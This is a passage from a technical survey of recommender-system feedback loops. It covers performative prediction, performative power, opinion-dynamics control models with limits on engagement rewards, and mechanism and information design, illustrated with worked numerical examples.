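Farina and Perdomo let the platform choose at random among its successive models, so they need no assumptions about how people react. The platform must use a "no-regret" training method, one whose average loss gets close to that of the best single model in hindsight. Such methods work even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data, so they also work on a reacting population, which can't be worse than that opponent. In the example that alternated between 0 and 1, retraining on all past data instead of only the latest round is enough to make the models approach 0.5, which is also the optimum.

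The guarantee covers so many cases partly because it is weak. It means that no other single model would have done much better on the data the mixture produced, but a different model would have produced different data. A platform stuck at its cap of 10 also satisfies it. Farina and Perdomo give rates only for training methods that need a convex loss, one shaped like a single bowl. The neural networks in current recommenders generally don't have such a loss.

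### Users with memory and a world that drifts

So far the population has reacted only to the current model. Someone's taste in music depends on years of recommendations, and Brown, Hod and Kalemaj extended the theory in 2022 to allow for such memory. In their version, the data move only part of the way towards the new model's distribution in each round:

$$D_t = (1-\alpha)\,D_{t-1} + \alpha\,D(\theta_t)$$

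Suppose α is 0.2 in the first example, with an ε of 0.25 and a starting push and response of 1. The response goes 1, 1.05, 1.09 and still ends up at 1.33, but it takes 15 rounds to cover 90% of the distance, compared with two rounds without memory. An owner who checked after two rounds would see just over a quarter of the eventual change.

Farina and Perdomo prove a version of their result for users with any kind of memory. It compares the platform's sequence of models with the best fixed model on the data that sequence produced. This comparison leaves out the most important effect of memory, that a different history of recommendations might have given users different tastes.

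*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how to include this by treating the problem as reinforcement learning. The state is the population's current behaviour, the action is the model to deploy, and the reward depends on how well the model does on the behaviour that follows. Training this way would come closer to finding the optimum than ordinary retraining does, but it would also give the software the same incentive to change people that a long-horizon recommender has.

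Behaviour also changes for reasons unrelated to the platform. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) combine the two kinds of change and study when retraining can keep up with a moving stable point. In the first example, if outside events raise the baseline response from 1 to 1.1, the stable push rises from 1.33 to 1.47. The feedback enlarges the 0.1 change by a third, and no one could tell from the logs alone how much of the increase the platform caused.

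The users in the logs may also react differently from everyone else. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove limits on what a platform can learn about all its potential users from those it already has. In the worst case, existing users behave as the model predicted while the wider population does the opposite. The researchers also find a trade-off between changing a population and learning from it. A growing app that gets good results with current users could therefore get worse results with new ones.

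### How much a platform can move people

How much an owner could gain by taking its influence into account depends on how much influence it has. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of this:

$$P = \sup_{f \in F}\; \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{u \in U} E\left[\mathrm{dist}\left(z(u),\, z_f(u)\right)\right]$$

Here *U* is a set of people, *z*(*u*) is what person *u* does now, and *z_f*(*u*) is what they would do if the platform took action *f*. Performative power is the largest average change any available action could cause. If the most effective action would change three people's weekly viewing of some genre by 10, 0 and 20 minutes, the platform's power over that viewing is 10 minutes.

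Performative power counts increases and decreases equally. A platform that made half its users watch ten minutes more and the other half ten minutes less would also have a power of 10 minutes, even though the average had not changed. It therefore measures how much a platform can change its users' behavior, and an owner who wants a particular result also needs to know the direction of the change.

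A platform's measured power depends on which people, behaviour and actions investigators choose to consider, so the same platform can have a lot of power over one thing and little over another. In the 2020 experiment on like-minded sources, Facebook greatly changed what people saw but barely changed their attitudes. An experiment can only put a lower limit on power, because an untested action might have a larger effect.

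Hardt and colleagues prove that a platform with little power loses little by ignoring its influence. Ordinary training on past data gives a loss at most 4*LP* above the optimum, where *L* is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. This limit can be very loose. In the first example, with pushes between 0 and 2 and data collected at 0, *P* is 0.5 and *L* is 2, so the limit is 4. Training on that data gives a push of 1 and a loss of −0.75, which is only 0.25 above the optimum.

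In one model of how competition affects a firm's power, people adapt to get a favourable decision from an algorithm. Suppose a recommendation is worth 100 to a video's creator, who could get 60 from another site. The creator will spend at most 40 on changing the video to suit the algorithm. When two firms offer identical services and people always use the better one, each firm's power falls to zero. Users of a real social network can't easily take their friends with them, so the result is probably better evidence about the value of easy switching than about the number of platforms.

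Hardt and colleagues show that when many firms share one population and each has little influence, they end up near the stable point, while firms that collude choose the optimal one. In the example, a monopolist would push with a strength of 2, two equal competitors with 1.6, and many competitors with about 1.33. If users were happiest at 1, competition would help them, but the push would still be stronger than they wanted.

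### An attempt to measure power over search

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how much a search engine can redirect clicks by rearranging its results. They were interested in the European Commission's case accusing Google of favouring its own shopping service. From September 2023 to January 2024, 85 volunteers used a browser extension that modified search pages before displaying them. At random, it either swapped two of the top three results, hid advertisements and shopping boxes, or left the page unchanged. The volunteers made 56,971 clicks, almost all of them on Google.

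Google's first result normally got 43% of clicks. When the extension moved it down one place, it got 24%, or 44% fewer clicks. When it was moved down two places, it lost more than half its clicks. On searches where Google normally showed a shopping box, advertisements, a box and a drop of one place together reduced its clicks by 66%.

This is strong evidence that a search engine can influence what people click, even through changes that test users did not seem to notice. The exact numbers are less certain for the general public, because the researchers recruited people they knew and trusted. The European Commission reported a similar effect for a drop of two places in Britain, which suggests that the volunteers were not very unusual. But people usually search for something specific and expect the best answer first, so the figures may not apply to a scrolling feed. The experiment also measured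 single searches, so it covered only the first two levels of steering.

Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call all the orders they tested "close to performatively stable". Retraining a search engine on raw clicks would have favoured whichever order users had been shown. Google's own order still seemed better, because its usual first result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when moved there. The clicks contained information about quality, but an engine would have to vary the order, or correct for position, to extract it.

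### Simulations of repeated retraining

Researchers worried about such self-confirming loops before the term "performative prediction" existed. In 2018, Allison Chaney and colleagues simulated how small initial biases can grow into large imbalances when users and algorithms adapt to each other. In 2019, Ray Jiang and colleagues showed how a recommender can narrow what people see by reinforcing its own choices, a process they called a degenerate feedback loop.

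In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) made the simulations more realistic by starting from the real histories of 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 listeners on the music service Last.fm. They simulated two years of choices with eight kinds of recommender, retraining each one every month on what the simulated users had chosen. The share of choices that users took from the recommendations varied between runs, from none to all.

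Barlacchi and colleagues measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if someone consumes all their items equally often and approaches 1 if a few items dominate. At the end of the two years, Last.fm users who relied more on recommendations had clearly more varied listening, while on Amazon the difference was small. But over time, each user's consumption became less varied, however much they relied on recommendations. The researchers conclude that comparing users at a single moment can hide a feedback loop that gradually narrows their choices.

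However, the recommenders may not have caused the narrowing. Barlacchi and colleagues tested several levels of reliance on recommendations, including zero, where users ignored them. When simulated users chose for themselves, 40% of the options they considered were things they had often consumed before and another 40% were generally popular, so some repetition was built in.

The measure may also exaggerate the trend. If it covers each user's whole history, as the definition suggests, it can rise while habits stay the same. Someone who every month buys coffee and one thing they have never bought before has a Gini coefficient of 0.17 after two months and 0.46 after two years.

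The evidence on the population as a whole is stronger because it comes from comparing different levels of reliance on recommendations. On Amazon, purchases usually became more concentrated as reliance increased. With one recommender, the Gini coefficient for all purchases rose from 0.71 with no reliance to 0.95 with complete reliance. With the same recommender, when 80% of choices came from recommendations instead of 20%, coffee purchases were 36% higher and electrical outlet purchases were 86% lower. A simpler method that recommends items similar to those a user already has sent more purchases to niche products. On Last.fm, concentration changed much less, whichever recommender was used.

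In both datasets, concentration grew more slowly over time, and Barlacchi and colleagues think it was levelling off. This looks like the settling that the theorem describes, although they did not check the theorem's conditions. On Amazon, purchases seemed to be settling with a few products taking most of the sales.

### What a platform could check

An owner knows its own loss, so it can check the conditions on β and γ, which often fail. Farina and Perdomo point out that two of the most common losses in machine learning, squared error and log loss, are not strongly convex unless engineers add a penalty. The losses of neural networks are usually not even convex. Retraining might still settle in these cases, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

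The sensitivity ε is harder to check because it depends on how people react. A platform could deploy different settings to random groups and measure how much their responses differ. But ε bounds the reaction to every possible change, including untested ones, and a short test would miss slow reactions.

Like the feed experiments, a small test would miss people's effects on each other. Suppose it finds an ε of 0.25, below the example's limit of 1. If each unit of change in everyone else's response moves a user's own response by a further 0.8, the sensitivity after a full launch is 0.25/(1 − 0.8), or 1.25. Retraining would then diverge on the whole platform, even though the test result implied that it would settle.

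The owner could instead track how much the settings change with each retraining. In the first example, they change by 1, then 0.25, then 0.06, each a quarter of the previous change. Changes that keep shrinking at a steady rate would be decent evidence that the loop is settling, even if the theorem's conditions fail. But the owner would have to keep the reward formula and the product unchanged in the meantime.

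To find out whether a better point exists elsewhere, the owner would have to try quite different settings across a whole region and keep them long enough for people to adapt, because shrinking steps would not show this. In the example, the owner would see the lower loss in a region with a push of 2.

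## How much reward for engagement a control model can bear

The theory of retraining concerns platforms that ignore their own influence on people, whereas control engineers include that influence in their models. They write equations for how users' opinions respond to recommendations, then calculate the policy that maximizes the owner's reward formula given those responses. They can then calculate how much an owner can reward engagement before the best policy pushes opinions to extremes. The answers are exact only for users who behave as the equations assume.

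### One reader and one news service

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, studied a very small version, with one reader, one issue and one news service. The reader's opinion *o* runs from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour), and each article takes a position *r* of either −1 or 1. Every headline moves the opinion, whether or not the reader clicks on it:

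$$o_{t+1} = \alpha\, o_0 + \beta\, o_t + \gamma\, r_t$$

The three weights add up to 1, and the starting opinion *o*₀ keeps pulling the reader's opinion back toward it. The chance of a click is ½ + ½*or*, so a reader with opinion 0.6 clicks on 80% of the articles in favour and 20% of those against. The service shows the position with the higher click rate so far, except with a small probability ε, when it shows the other.

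Suppose α and γ are both 0.15, ε is 0.05 and the reader starts at 0.3. If articles in favour take the lead, the reader's opinion settles at an average of 0.60 and they click 77% of the time. But a few early chance clicks can give the lead to articles against. The same reader then ends up at −0.30, on the other side of the issue, and clicks 63.5% of the time. With articles chosen at random, the average would be 0.15 and the click rate 50%.

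This service looks only for the position that gets more clicks. Although it has no plan to change readers, it makes most of them more extreme, and extreme readers click more. Showing the less popular position more often weakens both effects. If ε rises to 0.2, the reader who would have settled at 0.60 settles at 0.45, and clicks fall from 77% to 63.5%.

The continuing influence of users' starting opinions limits the damage. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a version of the model without this influence, in which opinions run from 0 to 1 and the service shows each user content at the nearer extreme. If each recommendation moves users a tenth of the way to that extreme, two users who start at 0.49 and 0.51 are at 0.17 and 0.83 after ten recommendations. The remedy in their survey is to mix in random content. If a fifth of recommendations were random, the average recommendation would be 0.1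 for the first user and 0.9 for the second, so with small steps their opinions would still drift to about those values.

### Opinions and weights in one set of equations

Mariano and Frasca extend the loop to a network of users and several topics, and let a recommendation take any position. On a single topic, user *i*'s opinion changes at the rate

$$\dot{x}_i = \sum_j g_{ij}(x_j - x_i) + a_i(b_i - x_i) + (u_i - x_i)$$

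The first term pulls the user's opinion towards those of their neighbours in the network, with strength *g* for each neighbour. The second pulls it back towards an inner belief *b*, with a strength *a* called anchoring. The third pulls it towards the recommended position *u*, and is zero when *u* matches the user's current opinion. With several topics, a further term lets an opinion on one affect opinions on the others.

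The recommender chooses *u* to minimise a cost added up over the whole future. For one user, the cost at each moment is

$$-w\,xu + p\,x^2 + d\,(x - \hat{x})^2 + e\,u^2$$

- The first term is the reward for engagement. It is largest when the opinion and the recommendation are strong and on the same side.
- The second penalises polarisation, which here means distance from a neutral opinion of 0.
- The third penalises drift from *x̂*, the opinion the user would settle on if there were no recommender.
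- The fourth penalises exposure to strong recommendations.

In a network, a fifth term penalises showing neighbours very different things. Mariano and Frasca prove that there is a single best policy, and that it brings opinions to rest at one point from any start, if

$$d + p > \frac{w^2}{4e}$$

The right-hand side is the most the owner can gain from engagement, after subtracting the penalty on exposure, per unit of squared opinion. For a fixed *x*, −*wxu* + *eu*² is smallest when *u* = *wx*/2*e*, where it equals −*w*²*x*²/4*e*. The condition therefore requires the penalties on an extreme opinion to outweigh anything the owner could gain from it.

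Because the engagement weight is squared, an owner who doubles it needs four times the penalties. If the weights differ between users or topics, the smallest penalties must be large enough for the largest engagement weight, even if they apply to different users or topics. Raising the reward for one enthusiastic group can therefore remove the guarantee for the whole platform.

### One user and one topic

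In the simplest case, there are no neighbours, all the penalties and the anchoring equal 1, and the inner belief is 0. The opinion then follows *ẋ* = −2*x* + *u*, and the cost is 2*x*² − *wxu* + *u*².

The best policy shows a fixed multiple of the current opinion. If that multiple is 2 − *r*, the opinion shrinks towards 0 at rate *r*, and the total cost from a starting opinion *x*₀ is

$$\frac{x_0^2}{2}\left[\frac{6-2w}{r} + w - 4 + r\right]$$

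This is smallest when *r* = √(6 − 2*w*). The last column of the table gives the resting opinion of a similar user whose inner belief is 0.1 instead of 0.

| Engagement weight *w* | What the recommender shows | Rate of return to rest | Resting opinion if inner belief is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.45*x* | 2.45 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.59*x* | 1.41 | 0.10 |
| 2.5 | *x* | 1.00 | 0.18 |
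| 2.8 | 1.37*x* | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 2.9 | 1.55*x* | 0.45 | 0.78 |

With no reward for engagement, the recommender shows people mild versions of the opposite view. When the reward is 2.5, it shows them content that matches their opinions exactly, and those opinions return to rest as fast as they would without a recommender. Above 2.5, it shows them content more extreme than their opinions, which slows the return.

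At a weight of 3 the rate reaches zero. Holding this user at an opinion *x* requires recommendations of 2*x*, at a cost of (6 − 2*w*)*x*² per unit of time. If the weight *w* is above 3, this cost is negative, so the owner does better by holding the user at an extreme forever, and better still the further out the extreme is, which means there is no finite optimum.

Mariano and Frasca's condition guarantees safety only up to √8, or about 2.83. It is conservative here because it ignores anchoring, which is how firmly people hold their beliefs. If the anchoring were 3 instead of 1, the true limit would be 4.5, but the condition would still give 2.83. For someone with anchoring of about 0.41 or less, 2.83 is the true limit. The condition is useful to a platform that can't measure anchoring, since it holds for everyone.

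A more serious problem is that the condition guarantees that a person's opinion will settle, but not that it will settle somewhere good. At a weight of 2.8, which satisfies the condition, someone with an inner belief of 0.1 settles at 0.40, so the recommender has quadrupled the strength of their opinion. At a weight of 2, the same person settles at 0.10, where they would have been without the recommender. An owner who wanted to leave people's opinions alone would need to calculate where those opinions will settle as well as check the condition.

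### Best policies that go wrong

When the condition fails, the recommender can follow its formula perfectly and still produce results nobody wanted. Mariano and Frasca (2026) classify these failures in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*.

In one type, the cost can't detect that opinions are running away. Take the same user, but with penalties on polarisation and drift that add up to 9 and an engagement weight of 6. The two sides of the condition are then exactly equal, and the cost is

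$$9x^2 - 6xu + u^2 = (u - 3x)^2$$

The recommender reduces the total cost to zero by always showing three times the current opinion, which makes the opinion grow at rate 1, doubling about every 0.7 units of time. The owner penalised extreme opinions heavily, but the engagement they bring exactly cancels the penalty. A dashboard that tracked only the total cost would therefore show a perfect score while the opinion grew.

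In another type, an optimal policy exists but settles some opinions and leaves others diverging. In one example with a single user and two topics, engagement weights of 6 and 3 and suitable penalties make the opinion on the first topic grow at a rate of 1, while the opinion on the second settles at a rate of about 0.7. In another example, ten users are all connected to each other. On one topic, their disagreements shrink at a rate of 1.5 while their average opinion grows at 0.5, so they increasingly agree as they all become more extreme. An owner who measured polarisation by how far users disagree would conclude that the recommender was reducing it.

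The third type is an optimum that no policy attains, which occurs in the one-user example when the weight is exactly 3. The total cost is then ½(*r* − 1)*x*₀², where *r* is the rate at which the opinion fades and *x*₀ is the starting opinion. For a starting opinion of 1, a rate of 0.1 costs −0.45 and a rate of 0.01 costs −0.495. Slower fading always lowers the cost, but a policy that never lets the opinion fade costs 0, which is worse than either. Software searching for the best policy would keep finding slower ones and never finish.

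Mariano and Frasca also add a penalty *c*(*u* − *x*)² for recommendations far from the user's current opinion. The condition becomes

$$d + p + c > \frac{(w+2c)^2}{4(e+c)}$$

In the one-user case with *c* equal to 1, the guaranteed limit rises only from 2.83 to 2.90, though the true limit rises from 3 to 3.5. The new penalty discourages the exaggerated recommendations that hold people at extremes. But it also discourages recommendations milder than people's current opinions, so it both helps and hinders an owner who wants to moderate opinions.

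### Steering with less information

The best policy for a network generally uses everyone's opinion to choose each person's recommendations. Such a policy is hard to compute for millions of users, and some of the information it needs may be private or missing. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, design policies in which each recommendation depends only on certain parts of the network.

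The method starts with a policy of the permitted form that makes opinions settle. The next step is to calculate the best point for them to settle at and add a constant to the policy that moves them there. The stability test divides the network into overlapping clusters and checks a separate inequality for each. If every cluster passes, the whole network is stable. The test can reject a policy that would have worked, because a weakness in one cluster might not matter in the network as a whole.

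They tried this on a simulated network of 20 users with opinions on three topics. Two restricted policies brought opinions to the same resting point as the unrestricted one, as the method ensures, but by different paths. The restriction was fairly mild. The researchers split the users into blocks of 6, 6 and 8, and the policies only had to avoid using opinions in the first block to choose recommendations for the third, and vice versa. This left 304 of the 400 possible links from one user's opinion to another's recommendations (counting each user's link to themselves), or 76%.

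Mariano and Frasca also used a mild reward for engagement in the simulation. They set its weight to 0.6, when the condition would have allowed up to about 2.9 with the other weights unchanged. The simulation is a fair demonstration of the method for an owner who cares a lot about polarisation and drift, but it is less informative about an owner who wants as much engagement as the condition allows. A loss of information might matter more in that case.

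Even the restricted policies need to know people's opinions, and platforms mostly see clicks. Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization*, replace the missing information with estimates. Their recommender tries to minimise

$$-\,\text{expected clicks} + \lambda \times \text{polarisation}$$

The recommender repeatedly moves each recommendation a small step in the direction that lowers this cost. To find that direction, it adds the recommendation's immediate effect on clicks to its later effect through changed opinions. A learned model estimates opinions and clicking habits from click rates. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking hidden quantities from noisy measurements, estimates how strongly opinions respond to recommendations. The recommender estimates the slope of the cost by making small changes and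 observing their effects.

The researchers prove that the combined system is stable around locally optimal solutions, which no small change would improve. The proof assumes that opinions settle by themselves under constant recommendations, and that they do so before the recommender acts again. The second assumption is hard to reconcile with a feed that updates many times a day, unless the platform adjusts the policy much less often. In simulations, taking the network into account reduced polarisation considerably while keeping engagement high.

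The choice of penalties matters here, as a small example shows. Suppose a user has an inner belief of 0.4, settles halfway between it and the recommendation, and clicks as in Rossi and colleagues' model. Suppose also that λ is 1 and polarisation is measured as *x*².

| Recommendation | Resting opinion | Chance of a click | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 85% | −0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 53% | −0.44 |
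| −1 | −0.3 | 65% | −0.56 |

The recommender does best by showing this person the most extreme material from the other side until they change sides. They end up closer to neutral than their inner belief was, and they click fairly often, so both parts of the cost are low. With Mariano and Frasca's drift penalty added at a weight of 1, the cost of the third option rises to −0.07, and the best recommendation becomes 0.2, which leaves the user at 0.3. An owner who penalises only polarisation may therefore get a recommender that converts people when it could have left their opinions roughly unchanged.

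### What the equations assume

Mariano and Frasca assume that the platform knows the network, the strength of each link and every user's anchoring, and that none of these change. A real platform knows who follows whom, but not how much those people influence each user. It could in principle estimate these numbers from clicks, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues show a way to do without some of them, but with a weaker guarantee.

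These results also assume that recommendations can be as extreme as the policy requires. At a weight of 2.9, the recommender shows people material 1.5 times as extreme as their own views, which someone must already have made. If recommendations have to stay between −1 and 1, opinions can't grow forever. With one user and a weight of 4, the steady state with the highest reward comes from showing the most extreme material available, which holds the user's opinion at 0.5. An owner who exceeds the limit on the weight should therefore expect opinions to get stuck near an edge. This may be harder to notice than runaway growth, because the system looks stable.

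The assumption that people always move towards what they see is more doubtful. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed the opposite about partisans in their simulation. If they are right, the random content that Rossi and colleagues use to moderate people's opinions could make them more extreme.

It is also doubtful that engagement means agreement. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that people also engage with content that offends them, as Facebook's experience with comments showed. If people engaged mainly with what they opposed, *w* would in effect be negative. The one-user model would then predict that a larger reward for engagement calms people down faster, which seems unlikely in a feed full of arguments. It would predict this because the recommender would show people the other side and they would move towards it.

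How much this matters depends on how strongly recommendations pull people. The equations above give the pull a strength of 1, the same as the anchoring in the one-user example. If it were only 0.1, holding someone at an opinion *x* would take recommendations of 11*x*, and the engagement weight at which this becomes profitable would rise from 3 to about 11. The 2020 Facebook experiment on like-minded sources found no measurable effect on attitudes, which suggests that the pull on political opinions is weak compared with everything else that holds them in place. If so, an owner could reward engagement heavily without sending political opinions out of control. Tastes in music or video may have weaker anchors, so the limit for them could be much lower.

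All the users in these studies are simulated or purely mathematical, so a company could not copy the limits of 2.83 and 3 as settings. The finding most likely to carry over is that the danger depends on the ratio of the engagement reward to the penalties. Many real reward formulas contain no penalty for extreme or shifting opinions. When *p* and *d* are both zero, no positive engagement weight satisfies the condition, and only people's attachment to their own beliefs can keep opinions stable. In the one-user example, it does so up to a weight of 2.

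### Users who leave

Mariano and Frasca's users never quit. In De Pasquale and colleagues' toy platform, ignored users leave and newcomers resemble the current users. If *s* is the smaller group's share of users, the average change in each round is

$$s_{t+1} = s_t - 0.1\, s_t(1 - s_t)$$

The 0.1 is the gap between the two groups' chances of receiving a recommendation, 40% and 50%. The smaller group's share of users falls from 49.5% to about 10% in 21 rounds. If everyone in the smaller group were neutral on some issue and everyone in the larger group were at 0.5, the platform's average opinion would rise from 0.25 to 0.45 without anyone changing their mind. A penalty on each user's drift would not capture this shift, because the users who stayed have the same opinions as before.

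Giving both groups a 45% chance would keep the mix steady on average. The owner would give up some engagement, since the share of users receiving a recommendation would stay at 45% instead of rising towards 50%. De Pasquale and colleagues argue that a recommender that plans for the long run may accept such a loss, because keeping both groups active can be worth more later. Whether it is worth more depends on how the owner values a varied user base. In the toy platform, an owner who counted only recommendations delivered would be better off letting the smaller group leave.

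Creators can leave too, which gives users less to choose from. In another of the survey's examples, a platform has two groups of 100 users and one group of 10. One creator is very popular with both large groups, and another makes work that the small group values at 0.9 out of 1. If the platform shows everyone their favourite, the second creator reaches under 5% of users and quits, and the small group is left with work it values at only 0.2. Creators in this example become more likely to stay than leave once they reach 10% of users. For the second creator to reach that share, the platform would have to show the work to about a dozen people in one of the large groups. They value it at 0.4, compared with 0.9 for their favourite, so the total value users get in that round would fall by about 3%.

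A minimum for every creator would also force the platform to promote a third creator, whose work hardly anyone wants. De Pasquale and colleagues therefore suggest setting each creator's minimum in proportion to how much users would value the work. This protects the niche creator without promoting the unwanted one, but the platform has to know how much users would value the work before showing it to them.

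## Rules that make self-interest serve the goal

A recommender that plans around people's reactions takes those reactions as given, but a designer who writes the rules of an activity can sometimes shape them by setting rewards so that what is best for each person also produces what the designer wants. Economists call this mechanism design. Cristianini and Scantamburlo (2019), in *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation*, describe it as working backwards, because the designer chooses the goal first and then the rules. Auctions are the standard example, and another is rewards that discourage creators from crowding into one topic.

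### A game that labels pictures

In 2003 search engines found pictures mainly by the text around them, and Google's first image result for "car" was a map of Chicago. Paying people to label every picture on the Web would have cost too much. Von Ahn and Dabbish's *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004) describes a way to get the labels from people playing for fun.

The ESP game shows the same picture to two strangers, who type guesses until they both type the same word. The pair then earns points and moves on to the next picture, with a large bonus for agreeing on 15 pictures in two and a half minutes. The players can't communicate or see each other's guesses. They share only the picture, so the easiest way to score is to name what is in it. The matching word becomes a label for the picture, although nobody asked the players to describe it.

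In four months, 13,630 people playing the ESP game produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 pictures, and more than 80% of them played on more than one day. Fifteen people who had never played judged the first six labels on each of 20 pictures. On average, they said they would use 5.1 of the six to describe the picture to someone who couldn't see it, and that 0.1 had nothing to do with the picture. Google bought a licence in 2006 and ran its own version of the game until September 2011, according to EduTechWiki's *ESP game* (2013).

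If everyone typed "a" for every picture, everyone would score faster, and no single player would gain by going back to honest words, so typing "a" is also an equilibrium, but one that is useless to the designer. Von Ahn and Dabbish made this equilibrium hard to reach by pairing players at random and refusing pairs with the same internet address. If 1% of players had secretly agreed on "a", two of them would have met in only about one pairing in 10,000. If the average time to agreement dropped suddenly, the designers could also pair players with recordings of earlier games.

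The points also rewarded agreement rather than detail, which favours general words such as "man" or "picture". Each agreed word therefore became taboo for the next pair who saw the image, up to six words per image, so later players had to be more specific. Even here the score only approximated the designers' goal, but they could read the words players produced and fix the rule.

The ESP game works because players earn points by typing a word that a stranger independently typed, which is very nearly what the designer wants them to do. A media feed can score a comment, but its owner may want a civil conversation or a satisfied reader, and software can't reliably recognise either. A feed also lacks the check that independent answers provide, since users see each other's posts and like counts and can organise. And the ESP game's designer needs nothing more from players once they have produced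 the label, whereas a feed owner who wants a less divided public needs people to be different after they leave.

A platform could use the game for the narrower job of labeling abusive posts. It might show a post to two strangers and reward them for agreeing on whether it is abusive. That would probably produce decent labels for training software, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to make their posts less abusive.

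### A hundred drivers and two roads

Traffic is a harder case because drivers may have good reason to refuse even when the designer specifies exactly which road to take. Suppose 100 drivers travel between the same two towns every morning. One road always takes 60 minutes. The other takes 0.6 minutes for each driver on it, so it takes 6 minutes with 10 drivers and 60 with all 100.

If drivers choose for themselves, all 100 take the second road, because it is never slower than the first. Each then spends 60 minutes on it. If they split evenly, the 50 on the second road would take 30 minutes and the 50 on the first would take 60. The average would be 45 minutes, the lowest of any split.

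Game theorists call this a congestion game, and they call the ratio of the selfish result to the best one the price of anarchy. Here it is 60/45, or 4/3. Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025) note in *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* that 4/3 is the worst possible ratio when travel times rise in a straight line with traffic.

The even split doesn't last by itself. A driver who switches from the slow road to the fast one arrives in 30.6 minutes instead of 60. The switch adds 0.6 minutes to the trip of each of the 50 drivers already on the fast road, or 30 minutes in total, but the switcher has no reason to consider that delay.

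The textbook remedy is a toll. If the toll on the fast road is worth 30 minutes of a driver's time, taking either road is equivalent to a 60-minute trip, and drivers stay evenly split. They are then no better off than before unless they get the money back. Sharing it equally would give each driver the equivalent of 15 minutes, leaving everyone with the equivalent of a 45-minute trip. A toll also deters rich drivers less than poor ones.

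In *Pigovian Transport Pricing in Practice*, Hintermann, Schoeman and colleagues (2026) tested transport charges on travellers in Swiss cities. They gave people a budget, tracked them by GPS for eight weeks and deducted the costs each trip imposed through congestion, accidents, pollution and climate damage. These costs fell significantly, mainly because people drove less and used other kinds of transport. This is good evidence that prices change behaviour, but it doesn't show that they spread drivers better across roads. Carissimo and colleagues make the same point about road pricing in general.

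### Advice that drivers have reason to follow

An operator who can't charge anyone can still give advice. Economists who study information design ask what such advice can achieve when people follow it only if it suits them. Their answer starts from the obedience constraint. If a driver is told to take road *r*, then for every other road *r′*,

$$E[\text{time on } r \mid \text{told } r] \;\le\; E[\text{time on } r' \mid \text{told } r]$$

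The driver works out both sides knowing how the operator chooses its advice. *Information design in Bayesian routing games* (2023) also sets out the revelation principle: whatever an operator can achieve with any kind of message, it can achieve with recommendations that meet this constraint.

In the example, the constraint rules out the even split, because a driver told to take the slow road knows that 50 others are on the fast one and switches. Advice becomes useful when the operator knows something that the drivers don't.

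Suppose an accident adds 120 minutes to the second road one day in five, and only the operator knows which days those are. On accident days it sends everyone to the first road. On normal days it sends 50 drivers there, chosen at random, and tells each driver privately. Someone told to take the first road can't tell which kind of day it is. Given that advice, the chance of an accident is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one in three. The second road would take this driver 120.6 minutes if there is an accident and 30.6 if there isn't, or 60.6 on average. The first road takes 60, so the driver follows the advice.

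| What drivers learn | Normal day | Accident day | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.6 min | 117.6 min | 60 min |
| Whether there is an accident | 60 min | 60 min | 60 min |
| Private advice only | 45 min | 60 min | 48 min |

Telling everyone the truth is no better on average than telling them nothing, because on normal days they all crowd the second road. The private advice saves 12 minutes a day, and nobody who understands the scheme would gain by ignoring the advice. *Reducing Congestion Through Information Design* (Das, Kamenica and Mirka, 2025) shows more generally that well-chosen information can reduce congestion when road conditions are uncertain.

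The scheme can fail if the radio reports accidents, because a driver sent to the slow road on a morning without one will switch. It can also fail because drivers may disagree about how common accidents are, a problem that *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games* (2026) addresses. Someone who thinks accidents happen one day in ten would disobey, expecting the trip to take 47 minutes. If accidents really were that rare, the operator could send only 34 drivers to the slow road on normal days, and the average on those days would rise to 46.5 minutes.

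A news feed must satisfy something like an obedience constraint every time a user decides whether to keep scrolling. But a road operator has an advantage over the feed because a driver wants one thing, a short trip, and the operator and the driver measure it the same way.

### Steering drivers who are still learning

Carissimo and colleagues drop the assumption that drivers work all this out. Their drivers are simple learning programs, presented as a thought experiment about self-driving vehicles. The road network comes from the Braess paradox. Each of two routes combines a road that always takes 1 unit of time with a road whose travel time equals the share of drivers on it. If half the drivers use each route, every trip takes 1.5. A shortcut that takes no time is then added between the two roads whose times depend on traffic. Everyone takes it to avoid the fixed-time roads, and every trip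 takes 2. The price of anarchy is again 4/3.

Each driver keeps a table with a row for every signal the recommender can send and a column for every route. An entry *Q* is the driver's running estimate of how good that route is after that signal. The driver looks at the row for today's signal, usually takes the route with the highest entry, and now and then tries one at random. In the main simulations the driver then updates the entry by

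$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + 0.1\,\left[r - Q(s,a)\right]$$

where *s* is the signal, *a* the route and *r* the travel time with a minus sign in front. The signals need not name a route. They could be colours.

Suppose that after a red signal a driver rates the shortcut at −1.5 and the upper route at −1.6. The recommender shows red on three days when the shortcut is jammed and takes 2. The shortcut's rating falls to −1.55, −1.595 and then −1.636, which is below the upper route's −1.6, so the driver now usually takes the upper route after a red signal. Once traffic has divided evenly, the shortcut would take only 1, but the driver rarely tries it after a red signal and so rarely finds this out. The recommender has led the driver to a false belief, and Carissimo and colleagues use the word "tricking" for this.

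Steering potential is the share of all possible combinations of routes that the recommender could produce today by choosing signals. With two drivers and three routes, there are nine combinations. If one driver would take either of two routes depending on the signal, and the other takes the shortcut whatever the signal, the recommender can produce two of the nine.

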